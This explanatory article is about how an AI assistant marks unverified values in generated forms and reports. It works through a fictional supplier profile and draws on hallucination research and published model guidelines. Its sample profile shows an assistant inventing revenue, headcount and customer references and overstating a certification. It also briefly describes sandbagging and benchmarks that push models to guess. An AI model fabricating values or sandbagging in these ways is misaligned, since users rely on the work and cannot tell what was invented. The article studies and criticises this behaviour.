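# How an AI assistant should mark generated content as provisional

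## What makes generated content provisional

Provisional content is text or data that someone still has to check or complete before using it. Offices have long used it, as when a clerk pencils in a figure or a lawyer leaves a blank for the closing date. Large language models, the systems behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce provisional content that is harder to recognize. A language model writes by choosing one likely word after another, and it can turn a few lines of notes into a complete-looking letter, report or form in seconds. If a figure is missing from the notes, the model can fill the gap with a plausible one that looks the same on the page as a figure someone had looked up.

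### The supplier profile

Suppose a purchasing department wants a profile of a small (fictional) foundry before ordering from it. The form has eight fields. A field is one place in a document, form or data record that calls for a specific fact, such as a date, a figure or a name. The buyer gives the form to an AI assistant that cannot search the web, together with a one-page letter, which is all the assistant has to go on:

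> Hexley Castings Ltd
> Registered office: 12 Foundry Lane, Oxbury
> 3 March 2026
>
> Dear Ms Arden,
>
> Thank you for your interest in our aluminium pump housings. We take quality seriously and are working towards ISO 9001. Brackwater Pumps, who buy their housings from us, would be glad to tell you about our work.
>
> J. Pell, Sales

The assistant returns this profile:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
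| Legal name | Hexley Castings Ltd |
| Registered address | 12 Foundry Lane, Oxbury |
| Year founded | 1987 |
| Number of employees | 42 |
| 2025 revenue | £4.2 million |
| Quality certification | ISO 9001 certified |
| Payment-risk rating (low, medium or high) | Low |
| Three customer references | Brackwater Pumps; Northmere Hydraulics; Sallow Marine |

The table looks finished, but only the name and address entries come straight from the letter. The founding year, headcount, revenue and payment-risk rating have no source. Among the customer references, Brackwater Pumps is in the letter, but the other two may not exist. The error in the certification entry is easier to miss because the letter does mention ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management. According to the letter, though, the company is "working towards" the standard, so it does not yet hold the certificate. This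 error is called strengthening, which means restating a source as more certain or more general than it is.

An entry like the founding year is an unsupported value, meaning that neither the supplied material nor any source the assistant has consulted backs it up. Such a value may still be true, as 1987 may be for Hexley. A fabrication is an unsupported value presented as known. If the entry read "1987 (guess; the letter gives no date)", it would still be unsupported, but it would not be a fabrication.

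Researchers more often speak of hallucination, by which they usually mean a plausible falsehood. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) mentions a common alternative definition, under which a hallucination is text with no grounding in the training data or the prompt. The buyer can check more easily whether an entry is supported than whether it is true, since she can compare it with the letter at her desk but cannot find out there what Hexley earned. She also needs a stricter test than the alternative definition, because a figure that a model has retained from its training is poor evidence for someone who cannot see where it came from.

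### Why models guess

The assistant could have left the doubtful entries out. This is called abstention, and it can apply to one field or a whole request. Models often fail to abstain even when the user invites them to. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Part of the cause is pretraining, the first stage of training, which fits a model to a huge body of text by having it predict the next word. The text isn't labelled as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to that paper, compares the task with labelling pet photographs. With enough pictures, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no number of pictures will teach it each pet's birthday, because birthdays follow no pattern. Similarly, a model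 can learn spelling, which follows patterns, but it may learn very well what sort of number to give for a small foundry's headcount without ever learning the actual number.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) turned this into a theorem in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They compared writing with the seemingly easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid, and proved that a pretrained model's error rate in writing is at least twice its error rate in sorting, minus two correction terms. The first is the ratio of valid answers to wrong ones, which is small for a birthday because 364 dates are wrong. The second measures miscalibration, which pretraining tends to keep low. Where no pattern separates true statements from false ones, the model can only guess when sorting, so it must also make errors when writing. For arbitrary facts such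 as birthdays, if 20% of those in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of them wrong. The proof assumes error-free training text, so cleaner data would not remove the problem.

Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on about 70% of such days. With good calibration, the buyer would know how far to trust a guess, but the guess would still be unsupported. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model could be wrong every time and still have no calibration error if it gave each answer a confidence of zero.

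Later stages of training can teach a model to abstain, and to some extent they do, but the tests developers use to compare models encourage guessing. Most give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring, while "I don't know" has none. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, only WildBench, which grades replies to real user chats, gave even minimal credit for admitting uncertainty. Its ten-point scale may still put "I don't know" (3 or 4 points) below an answer with factual errors (5 or 6). *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a paper from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, also found that most benchmarks reward guessing over abstaining.

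Developers who compare models on accuracy alone can choose the one that gives more wrong answers. In tests by Kalai and colleagues on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and gave no answer to the rest.

Some training also encourages models to answer confidently, because it relies on human ratings and raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). Usman (2026) showed in *PhantomFill* that a form can have the same effect by requiring an entry in every field.

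Models still guess, though how often varies widely. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall and penalises wrong answers but not refusals. As of December 2026, the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67. That implies roughly 12% wrong answers and 9% refusals or partial answers, so when it didn't give a fully correct answer, it gave a wrong one more often than not. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest share of wrong answers among responses that were not correct, at 4%. A gap that wide suggests that developers have considerable control over how often their models guess.

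### Why the text gives no warning

There is no reason to expect invented entries to read differently from the others. The model produced Hexley's address and revenue by the same process, and grammar and format are what it has learned best. Invented values also tend to be precise. Kalai and colleagues observe that a bluff about a date is often "September 30" rather than "Sometime in autumn". Similarly, "£4.2 million" looks like a figure copied from the accounts.

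One sign of fabrication lies outside the document. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes how fabricated short answers, also called confabulations, come out arbitrary or contradict each other when someone repeats the question. A second run of the supplier profile might well date Hexley to 1994, but the buyer has only the first run.

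*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well readers can judge whether a model's answer is right. Participants saw a question and the model's explanation of its answer, but not the probability the model had assigned to that answer, and estimated how likely it was to be correct. They tended to overestimate the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. The models in the study (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are now old. Most participants lacked the expertise to judge the multiple-choice answers themselves, but so does the buyer. Participants' estimates improved when the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, which shows that the default explanations had left out some available information about uncertainty.

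In its advice on using AI at work, the University of Iowa (2026) warns that a smoother draft can start to feel like evidence that the idea behind it is solid. Names, dates and numbers still need checking against the source.

### Marking origin and marking support

Much of the effort to label AI output goes into showing that a machine wrote the text, not that the text is provisional. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's summary, it requires providers of AI systems to add machine-readable marks to generated content, and organisations that use those systems to disclose deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). C2PA, one of the technical standards for labelling, defines Content Credentials,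 which record where a file came from and which tools changed it. A valid credential shows that this record is well-formed, free from tampering and signed by a trusted party, but not that the record or the content is true.

The buyer needs each unchecked entry in the Hexley profile to be marked as unchecked. An "AI-generated" label at the top would do little for her, because it would apply equally to the address, which is right, and the revenue, which the assistant made up. It also wouldn't cover a headcount that a colleague typed in from memory, which needs checking too.

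Experiments on news readers also treat origin and truth as separate questions. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 participants rated news fragments on one scale from machine to human and on another from fake to legitimate. The study used two scales because a machine's paraphrase of a true story is not misinformation, but a single real-or-fake question would treat it as such. Participants could not reliably tell machine text from human text, though the comparison was lopsided because about 98% of the fragments came from machines. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) reports separate results for AI-written texts that were true. Participants judged the origin correctly 44.6% of the time, worse than a coin toss, and the truth 65.8% of the time, so judging whether a machine wrote a text is a poor substitute for judging whether it is true.

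Under European law, checking a public-interest text can make its origin label unnecessary. According to the guidelines that the European Commission (2026) issued in July, the duty to label such a text does not apply if it has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The law firm Stephenson Harwood reads the guidelines as requiring substantive review rather than a cursory check, and any material change by an AI system after sign-off cancels the exemption. The rule does not cover the Hexley profile, which stays in the purchasing department, because the guidelines count a text as published only if a fairly large, indeterminate number of unrelated readers can access it.

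### Four ways to handle a doubtful field

An assistant that lacks a fact, or has only part of it, can do four things short of fabricating. For the Hexley profile they might look like this:

- Refuse the request: "I can't complete this profile, because the letter doesn't contain most of the facts it asks for."
- Leave a placeholder, which is visible text that stands where a value is missing and names what is missing: "[2025 revenue: not in the supplier's letter, ask Hexley]"
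- Give a flagged value, which comes with a warning attached to it: "About 40 employees (my estimate; the letter gives no figure, please confirm)"
- Give a value with its source: "Working towards ISO 9001 (Hexley's letter, 3 March 2026)"

Refusing to fill in the form keeps invented details out of the file, but it also leaves out the name and address, which the letter supports. A buyer who finds many fields empty that the assistant could have filled with supported values will soon go back to filling in forms by hand. If the assistant leaves a placeholder, she has to phone for the missing value. A flagged headcount gives her a number to plan with, but somebody may later copy the number without the warning. A citation is the easiest to check because she only has to look at the letter, but the letter covers less than half of the form.

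## Deciding field by field: give a value, flag it, leave a gap or refuse

An assistant filling in the Hexley profile should choose among these four responses one field at a time. The letter gives the address but no hint of the revenue, so treating the two fields alike would mean either leaving out a known address or inventing a revenue figure. For each field, the assistant should work out where a value would come from and how likely it is to be right, then compare how much a mistake would harm the buyer with how much a gap would.

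### Where the value would come from

| Origin | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | The supplied material gives the value | Hexley's address, from the letterhead |
| Looked up | The assistant finds it in a source during the task | A founding date, from a company register |
| Calculated | The assistant works it out from other values | Revenue per employee |
| Recalled | The model produces it from what it retained in training | The year a famous carmaker was founded |
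| Inferred | The assistant reasons from what it knows to what it doesn't | A rough headcount, from the usual size of small foundries |
| Nowhere | The assistant has nothing to go on | Hexley's 2025 revenue |

A calculated value is supported only if all its inputs are. Dividing the invented revenue of £4.2 million by the invented headcount of 42 gives exactly £100,000 per employee. The arithmetic is correct, but the result is unsupported because both inputs are guesses.

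A recalled value can be hard to tell from a guess. OpenAI (2025) gave an example in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, which publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. The example uses MD5 hashes, which are 32-character strings that a program computes from a piece of text. The hash of "hello" appears in so many programming tutorials that a model may well remember it, so OpenAI accepts the model giving it from memory. The hash of "gremlin" is much rarer, so the model should send the user to a tool that computes hashes. In OpenAI's example of a bad reply, the model gives the hash of "hello" instead, which looks just as plausible to anyone who hasn't run the tool. A value the model remembers accurately may also be out of date. If a user asks for the population of Paraguay, OpenAI wants the model to search the web rather than repeat the 2022 census figure.

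An assistant should separate its inferences from the facts around them. When a user asks why one company wants to buy another, OpenAI prefers an answer that begins with what reports suggest, adds a further motive introduced with "might", and notes that neither company has confirmed anything. OpenAI rejects answers that state a single motive as fact or dismiss the whole matter as speculation.

A single field can mix sourced and unsourced content. The customer references contain one name from the letter and two with no source, so the assistant should treat each name as a separate field. A field can also rest on a false assumption. If the form asked for Hexley's ISO 9001 certificate number, the assistant should write that Hexley has not said it holds a certificate, because a number or even an unexplained gap would suggest that one exists. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an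 August revision of the Spec clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

The assistant can misjudge where an entry came from, as it did with the certification. A simple test is whether it can point to the words that support the entry.

The assistant can also look for a better source for a value before leaving a gap. OpenAI's 2025 guidance is to check the context and trusted outside sources first, and to ask the user only if doubt remains. The Hexley assistant cannot search the web, so it can ask the buyer as soon as it has read the letter. If the buyer has Hexley's latest accounts, one request could supply the revenue and perhaps the headcount.

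### How likely the value is to be right

For a value copied from the letter, the main risks are a copying error and a mistake in the letter itself. For a recalled or inferred value, the most readily available evidence of reliability is the model's own behaviour. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) sorts measures of a model's uncertainty into three families: the probabilities the model assigns to its words, the agreement between its repeated answers, and the confidence it states when asked.

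A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. To score a word such as "uncertainty", which a model may split into "un", "certain" and "ty", Villavicencio and colleagues averaged the logarithms of the three probabilities, converted the average back into a probability, and subtracted that from one. Averaging keeps long words from scoring badly just for being long, but it can hide a token with a low probability. Suppose the model wrote Hexley's revenue as "£", "4", ".2" and "million", with probabilities of 0.99, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.95. The chance of that exact sequence is about 2%, but the averaged probability is 37%.

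More fundamentally, these probabilities apply to wording rather than facts. "Brackwater Pumps" and "Brackwater Pumps Ltd" name the same customer, but the model splits probability between them, so each looks less certain than the fact is. Conversely, once the model has written "Sallow", the word "Marine" may follow with high probability whether or not a company called Sallow Marine exists. The developers of many commercial models also don't give users access to the probabilities.

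Measuring agreement between repeated answers avoids the problem of wording, provided there is a way to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. The assistant answers the question ten times, and if seven answers give 1987, the score is 70%. This takes about ten times as much computing as answering once. It catches guesses that vary from run to run but misses errors that the model repeats. For example, if all ten runs turn "working towards ISO 9001" into "certified", the score is 100% even though the entry is wrong.

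The easiest method is to ask the model for a confidence between 0 and 100%, which works with any model. But the model produces that number the same way it produces the entry, and the number tends to be too high. Villavicencio and colleagues cite evidence that it becomes more faithful when the model first reasons step by step. They kept poor scores in their own experiment so that it would reflect current methods, which often stay overconfident when the answer is wrong. Their answers came from GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, so the size of the problem may have changed. They did screen for clashes between methods, such as a high score for a whole answer whose individual steps all scored low. Someone using only one method would not see such a clash.

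The probability a model gives one answer also doesn't show how the rest is distributed. *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) compares two models that each give 40% to the correct answer on a multiple-choice question. One puts nearly all the rest on wrong answers, while the other puts 39% on "I don't know". An assistant that used only the 40% would treat the two alike, although the second model is close to leaving the question open.

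None of these methods compares the entry with Hexley's letter, so even a high score on all three leaves an unsupported value unsupported.

### What each choice is worth

The assistant now has to turn a probability into a choice. A simple cost rule takes the gap as its zero point, since with a gap the buyer has to find the fact herself, as she would have done without an assistant. Let *p* be the probability that the assistant's value is right. A right value saves her *C* minutes. A wrong value that she notices leaves her where a gap would have, so it counts as zero. A wrong value that slips through costs *L* minutes of repairs later. If she notices a wrong value with probability *q*, an unflagged value is worth on average

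*pC* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*L*

A flag makes her more likely to notice a mistake, which raises *q*, but checking takes her *k* minutes. The worth of a flagged value is therefore the same expression with the higher *q*, minus *k*.

Suppose a right value saves 5 minutes, a check takes 1 minute and an undetected error costs 300 minutes. Suppose also that the buyer notices 30% of wrong values without a flag and 80% with one. These figures are invented, though experiments on how often people miss errors in drafts could supply better ones. The results, in minutes saved, are:

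| Probability that the value is right | Unflagged value | Flagged value | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −16.5 | −2.5 | Gap |
| 0.95 | −5.8 | 0.8 | Flag |
| 0.98 | 0.7 | 2.7 | Flag |
| 0.995 | 3.9 | 3.7 | Unflagged value |
| 0.999 | 4.8 | 3.9 | Unflagged value |

Leaving a gap is best when the probability that the value is right is below about 0.94, flagging the value is best from there to 0.993, and giving it unflagged is best above that. A value with a 90% chance of being right should therefore stay out of the form. It is wrong one time in ten, and even with a flag, a fifth of those errors are missed, each wasting five hours. Flagging such values would waste an average of 6 minutes on missed errors and take another minute for checking, while the right values would save an average of only 4.5 minutes.

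Checking a flagged value takes one minute, which is more than the flag saves on average when the chance of an error is below 1 in 150. Flagging catches an extra half of the errors, and each one caught saves 300 minutes, so the average saving is 150 minutes multiplied by the chance of an error.

The thresholds fall steeply as errors get cheaper:

| Cost of an undetected error | Gap is best | Flag is best | Unflagged value is best |
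|---|---|---|---|
| 300 minutes | Below 0.94 | 0.94 to 0.993 | Above 0.993 |
| 30 minutes | Below 0.64 | 0.64 to 0.93 | Above 0.93 |
| 10 minutes | Below 0.43 | 0.43 to 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 2 minutes | Below 0.22 | Never | Above 0.22 |

A one-minute check is never worth doing when an error wastes only two minutes, as it does for someone who wants a rough draft to react to and will rewrite most of it anyway.

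Under this rule, a flag's usefulness depends heavily on people reading it. With a 300-minute error, flagging is never the best choice unless it raises the buyer's chance of noticing the error from 30% to at least about 44%. Flags may also get lost. If half of the people who use the value see a copy without the warning, the average chance of noticing the error falls from 80% to 55%, and leaving a gap is then best up to a 0.97 probability that the value is correct. An assistant that knows its output will go into a spreadsheet, where comments tend to disappear, should leave more gaps.

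No one can measure *p* finely enough to use the upper threshold as it stands. Ten repeated answers give a score in steps of ten percentage points, which is too coarse to separate 0.94 from 0.993. Past performance is better evidence, but to be 95% sure that a certain kind of entry is right more than 99.3% of the time, someone would have to check about 450 of them and find no mistakes. Hexley's address is easier to check because a program can compare the entry with the letter character by character, which isn't possible for a recalled value.

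So where errors could do serious harm, the decision should depend mostly on where the value came from. Supported values can go in unflagged, preferably with their source, but recalled or inferred values should be flagged or left out, however confident the model is. This is stricter than OpenAI's treatment of the "hello" hash, but the buyer is compiling a file that other people will rely on, and they will want to know where an entry came from. Where errors would do little harm, a rough estimate of *p* is good enough.

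### The supplier profile, entry by entry

Suppose the buyer wants the founding year and headcount only as background, so she loses 10 minutes to an error in either one and 300 minutes to an error in any other field. The other figures are unchanged. The probabilities below are also invented, but most of the choices would stay the same unless the probabilities were far off.

| Entry | Origin | Chance of being right | Choice |
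|---|---|---|---|
| Legal name: Hexley Castings Ltd | Stated | 0.999 | Value |
| Registered address: 12 Foundry Lane, Oxbury | Stated | 0.999 | Value |
| Year founded: 1987 | Nowhere | 0.03 | Gap |
| Number of employees: about 40 | Inferred | 0.5 | Flagged value |
| 2025 revenue: £4.2 million | Nowhere | 0.02 | Gap |
| Quality certification: working towards ISO 9001 | Stated | 0.999 | Value |
| Payment-risk rating: low | Inferred | 0.7 | Gap |
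| Customer reference: Brackwater Pumps | Stated | 0.999 | Value |
| The other two customer references | Nowhere | Below 0.01 | Gap |

A warning can do little to make up for a baseless figure, such as the £4.2 million revenue. Without a flag, the buyer would lose an average of 206 minutes to it. With a flag, she would still lose about an hour on average, because she would miss the error one time in five. The rest of the profile saves her about 20 minutes in total.

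The assistant should not guess Hexley's payment-risk rating, because the buyer may use it to decide whether to pay Hexley in advance, and she can't judge this foundry by what is true of most others. If most small foundries pay their bills on time, "low" may well be right for seven in ten of them, and the rule would favour a flagged value if the rating were only background. But when an error here is counted as 300 minutes, a 0.7 chance of being right is far below the threshold.

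For the headcount, by contrast, a flagged value is slightly better than a gap if the assistant gives a rounder number. Its original entry, 42, has perhaps one chance in thirty of being exactly right. "About 40", taken to mean anything from 25 to 60, might have even odds, which would make a flagged value worth half a minute more than a gap. OpenAI's 2025 guidance also recommends round numbers and ranges for uncertain quantities. In its example about large animals that went extinct in the last ice age, "over 100" and "100-150" species are acceptable, but 127 is not. Widening the range makes the value more likely to be right but less useful, so it raises *p* and lowers *C*. For example, "between 1 and 5,000 employees" would almost certainly be true but useless to the buyer.

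OpenAI's 2025 guidance is to leave out an uncertain detail if the response doesn't need it. The assistant can do this in a letter or report. If the buyer also wants a short covering note about Hexley, for example, the note can omit the founding year. The form doesn't allow this, because someone will see the empty box and wonder why.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The two companies have published documents on how their models should behave, and both cover uncertainty and unfinished work. OpenAI's October 2025 edition ranks the possible outcomes of a question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

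The cost rule gives the same order. With the 300-minute figures, the five outcomes are worth 5, 4, 0, −61 and −210 minutes. But OpenAI's ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than the next, and the choice depends on that. Guessing is often worthwhile when an error would do little harm, because the penalty for a hedged wrong answer is small, but rarely when an error would do serious harm. OpenAI partly addresses this with a separate rule of thumb that a model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should change what the user does, and take more care as the doubt and the possible harm increase.

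In one of OpenAI's examples, a model is given a hard competition math problem. It fails if it confidently presents a wrong solution or just says the problem is too hard. It has only "minor issues" if it reports what it tried, or if it gives an answer and states the assumption it isn't sure of. In another example, a user asks for a poem whose lines each have 9 or 13 syllables, and the model should write the poem and suggest that the user count the syllables.

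Invented facts are acceptable if nobody expects them to be true. OpenAI's example is a user who wants made-up government statistics for a satirical article. By the same reasoning, a buyer who wants dummy data to test her form could have a profile full of invented figures, as long as the file doesn't later pass for a real one. Under the 2025 edition, only an explicit instruction can override the default against misleading people, but cues in the context can override the advice on expressing uncertainty, which is a "guideline", the weakest level. A form with eight compulsory boxes and no space for comments might be a cue to leave out flags, but on this reading it could not be permission to make up the revenue.

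OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since, so individual rules may have changed. The August 2026 revision added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The current edition, from 29 October 2026, groups the guidance around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another is care, which includes doing work that people can rely on.

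In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) found the new edition similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. If he is right, the new examples will help little with an entry like Hexley's payment-risk rating. A published rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. The German site KIberblick, in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

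Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026). Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, so it is less likely to contain a ranking of outcomes. A summary page with the same title describes the honesty Anthropic wants as truthful, calibrated and non-deceptive.

In a passage of the constitution that Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks that if Claude takes on all or part of a task, it either do its best or make clear where it is falling short. Anthropic wants to prevent sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse work while passing it off as a real effort. The Hexley assistant fell short because it lacked the facts, but a complete-looking profile with half its entries invented still misleads the buyer in much the same way, because she cannot tell how much of the job is done.

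### The case against heavy marking

People ask an assistant for a draft because they want to use it. A profile with a warning on every line leaves the buyer nearly as much work as an empty form, and she may start to ignore the warnings. In March 2026 OpenAI updated one of its ChatGPT models, GPT-5.3 Instant, to cut "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", and said the update reflected user feedback. This shows that a large developer heard enough complaints about caveats to act on them. It is weak evidence that users would rather have an unmarked guess, because the release note gives no figures and the update also targeted overconfident wording.

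The summary page *Claude's Constitution* quotes Anthropic as saying that the risks of an unhelpful or overcautious Claude are "just as real to us" as those of a harmful or dishonest one.

The cost rule supports part of this complaint. Flagging Hexley's address would take a minute of the buyer's time and save her nine seconds on average. Flagging all four well-supported entries would waste more than three minutes, even if she kept reading flags as carefully as before. If she starts to skim them, the flag on the headcount stops being useful too.

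Placeholders can also be a nuisance. In one of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a user wants help with a Valentine's card for her husband. OpenAI counts a generic card that begins "My Dearest [Husband's Name]" as a failure and would rather the assistant asked about the husband first. The brackets correctly mark the missing name, but the main problem is that the assistant has no details about the couple and so can't write anything personal.

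The worst case is a blanket refusal, which withholds even the entries that the letter supports. Each of those entries becomes a needless gap, a field left without a value although the assistant could have supported one. Most real forms ask for something the user hasn't supplied, so an assistant that refuses whenever anything is missing will be useless for most of them.

These are good arguments against marking everything or refusing everything, but the assistant can decide field by field. In the same profile, it can enter the address without comment and leave the revenue blank. Researchers can test whether a model does this by asking it questions that the supplied material only partly covers. Under the rule, the assistant marks only doubtful fields, so a well-documented supplier's profile would have hardly any marks.

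Deciding field by field doesn't remove the conflict. The Hexley profile still has three empty fields and one that is two-thirds empty, and some buyers will find that unsatisfactory. But they also get a list of exactly what to ask J. Pell. If a buyer wants rough guesses, they can say so, and the assistant can lower all its thresholds because errors matter less. The assistant should not assume a buyer wants guesses merely because a form has a box for every answer.

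### When to refuse the whole request

Under the rule, a gap adds no work beyond what the buyer would have had anyway, so missing facts alone are almost never a reason to refuse. Even if an error would waste 10,000 minutes, the assistant would only need to leave more gaps, because a flagged value would have to be right more than 99.8% of the time. Refusing makes sense when the partly completed document would itself do damage, or when the missing part is the whole point of the document.

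Suppose the buyer asks the assistant to write a reference for Hexley in the name of Brackwater Pumps. The letter says Brackwater would be glad to talk about Hexley's work, but not what Brackwater would say. A reference consists of the customer's own judgement, so a placeholder would have to replace the entire text. The assistant should decline to write it and offer to draft an email asking Brackwater for one. It should also decline if the buyer wants a plausible revenue figure to get the profile past the finance department, because she would delete any flag before sending it on and the finance department would be misled.

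A person who signs a declaration that "all the information above is complete and correct" vouches for every field, so an assistant that completes and submits such a form automatically cannot honestly submit it with gaps. It can fill in the fields it has evidence for, but it should refuse to submit the incomplete form.

The assistant should also stop when it is unsure which thing the document describes. If the buyer's records listed two companies called Hexley Castings and the letter didn't make clear which one had written, every entry might belong to the wrong firm, even those copied correctly. The assistant should ask the buyer which company it is and fill in nothing until she answers.

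In most of these cases, "I can't help with that" is the wrong reply. In another of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The model fails if it guesses ibuprofen or merely says that it can't answer. It should say that it can't read the label and ask for the name of the medicine.

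## Wording placeholders and hedged values in a document

The Hexley profile now needs placeholders for the founding year, revenue, payment-risk rating and two customer references, and a flag on the headcount. Whether readers can find each mark, understand it and know what to do about it depends largely on its wording.

### Writing a placeholder

A placeholder that names the missing fact and who can supply it, such as "[2025 REVENUE - HEXLEY TO SUPPLY]", is better than "TBC". Hexley knows its own revenue, but the payment-risk rating probably has to come from the buyer's finance department. If both were marked "TBC", the buyer would have to work out whom to ask for each.

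All placeholders in a document should share one form, so that a single search finds them. Journalists write "TK", short for "to come", because those two letters rarely occur together in English. A case-sensitive search also skips the few exceptions, such as "catkin". Square brackets are nearly as rare in business documents, and the assistant can name the missing fact inside them. A database field may reject brackets, in which case the assistant needs a code for "unknown" instead.

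Google Cloud's *Draft a first pass at a routine legal document* applies these ideas to Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI assistant for businesses. Its sample prompt is for a letter telling a shop to stop using a client's brand name. The prompt lists the only facts Gemini may treat as established and requires a bracketed placeholder in capitals for every unknown. For legal authorities, the model can use "[CITE - ATTORNEY TO SUPPLY]" instead of inventing a case.

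The prompt also tells Gemini to use the same placeholder text for the same fact throughout, so the lawyer can fill in that fact everywhere with one find-and-replace. If the Hexley profile said "[2025 REVENUE]" in one paragraph and "[TURNOVER]" in another, the buyer might fill in only one of them, or give two different figures. Different facts also need clearly different text. Google's sample letter uses "[DATE]" for the date of the letter and "[DATE CLIENT LEARNED OF USE]" for the other date, but a hurried reader could easily mix up its "[RECIPIENT ADDRESS]" and "[RECIPIENT LOCATION ADDRESS]".

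The words around a placeholder can introduce unsupported claims. "Revenue rose to [2025 REVENUE]" would imply that Hexley's revenue grew. Google's sample letter avoids this problem by stating only that the client "uses" its brand name, because the prompt doesn't mention whether the client has registered the name.

After the letter, Gemini lists the assumptions it avoided making, the facts still needed and the decisions that require an attorney. These lists can cover gaps that have no placeholder in the letter, such as which shop used the name first, which is usually the pivotal fact, according to Gemini. However, the sample list of facts still needed omits some of the letter's placeholders, including the date the client learned of the rival shop. A lawyer who worked only from that list would leave gaps in the letter. An assistant should therefore start the list with one entry for each placeholder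 and then add any other missing facts. Google presents the letter as an example and gives no figures on how reliably Gemini follows the rules.

### Wording a hedge

A hedge should apply to one value and say what is uncertain about it. Most of the following attempts fall short:

| Wording | Problem |
|---|---|
| "Some details may need checking." | The buyer can't tell which ones. |
| "Hexley may have about 40 employees and revenue of £4.2 million." | "May" could apply to the headcount alone or to both figures. |
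| "Hexley probably has about 40 employees." | The buyer doesn't know why the figure is doubtful or how to settle it. |
| "Hexley has about 40 employees (AI estimate; the letter gives no figure; Hexley to confirm)." | None |

A model's use of words such as "probably" is a poor guide to how likely a claim is to be true. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) notes that such terms depend heavily on context and often do not match the model's internal confidence. Earlier studies reviewed in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) found that models hedge too little and choose their hedging words inconsistently. Stating the reason for doubt, such as "the letter gives no figure", is more useful because the reader can check it.

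*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hedges change what people accept. The researchers gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that most laypeople couldn't answer, and let them consult any source. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot, and half of these answers were wrong. The first of these three groups saw no hedges. In the second, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and in the third, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The hedges were placed at random, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong.

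| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Gave the same answer when the AI was wrong | Answered correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 67.0% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 52.2% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 59.9% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 35.3% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, the gain in accuracy came from the questions the AI got wrong. Impersonal hedges had effects in the same direction, but the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance.

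People still responded to the impersonal hedges. Participants who saw them agreed with 70.9% of the hedged answers and 84.7% of the unhedged ones, a significant difference. They may have taken the absence of a hedge as a sign of reliability, which would have hidden the effect in the group's average. When the AI was right, an impersonal hedge cut participants' accuracy by about 12 percentage points, compared with 3 or 4 for a first-person hedge.

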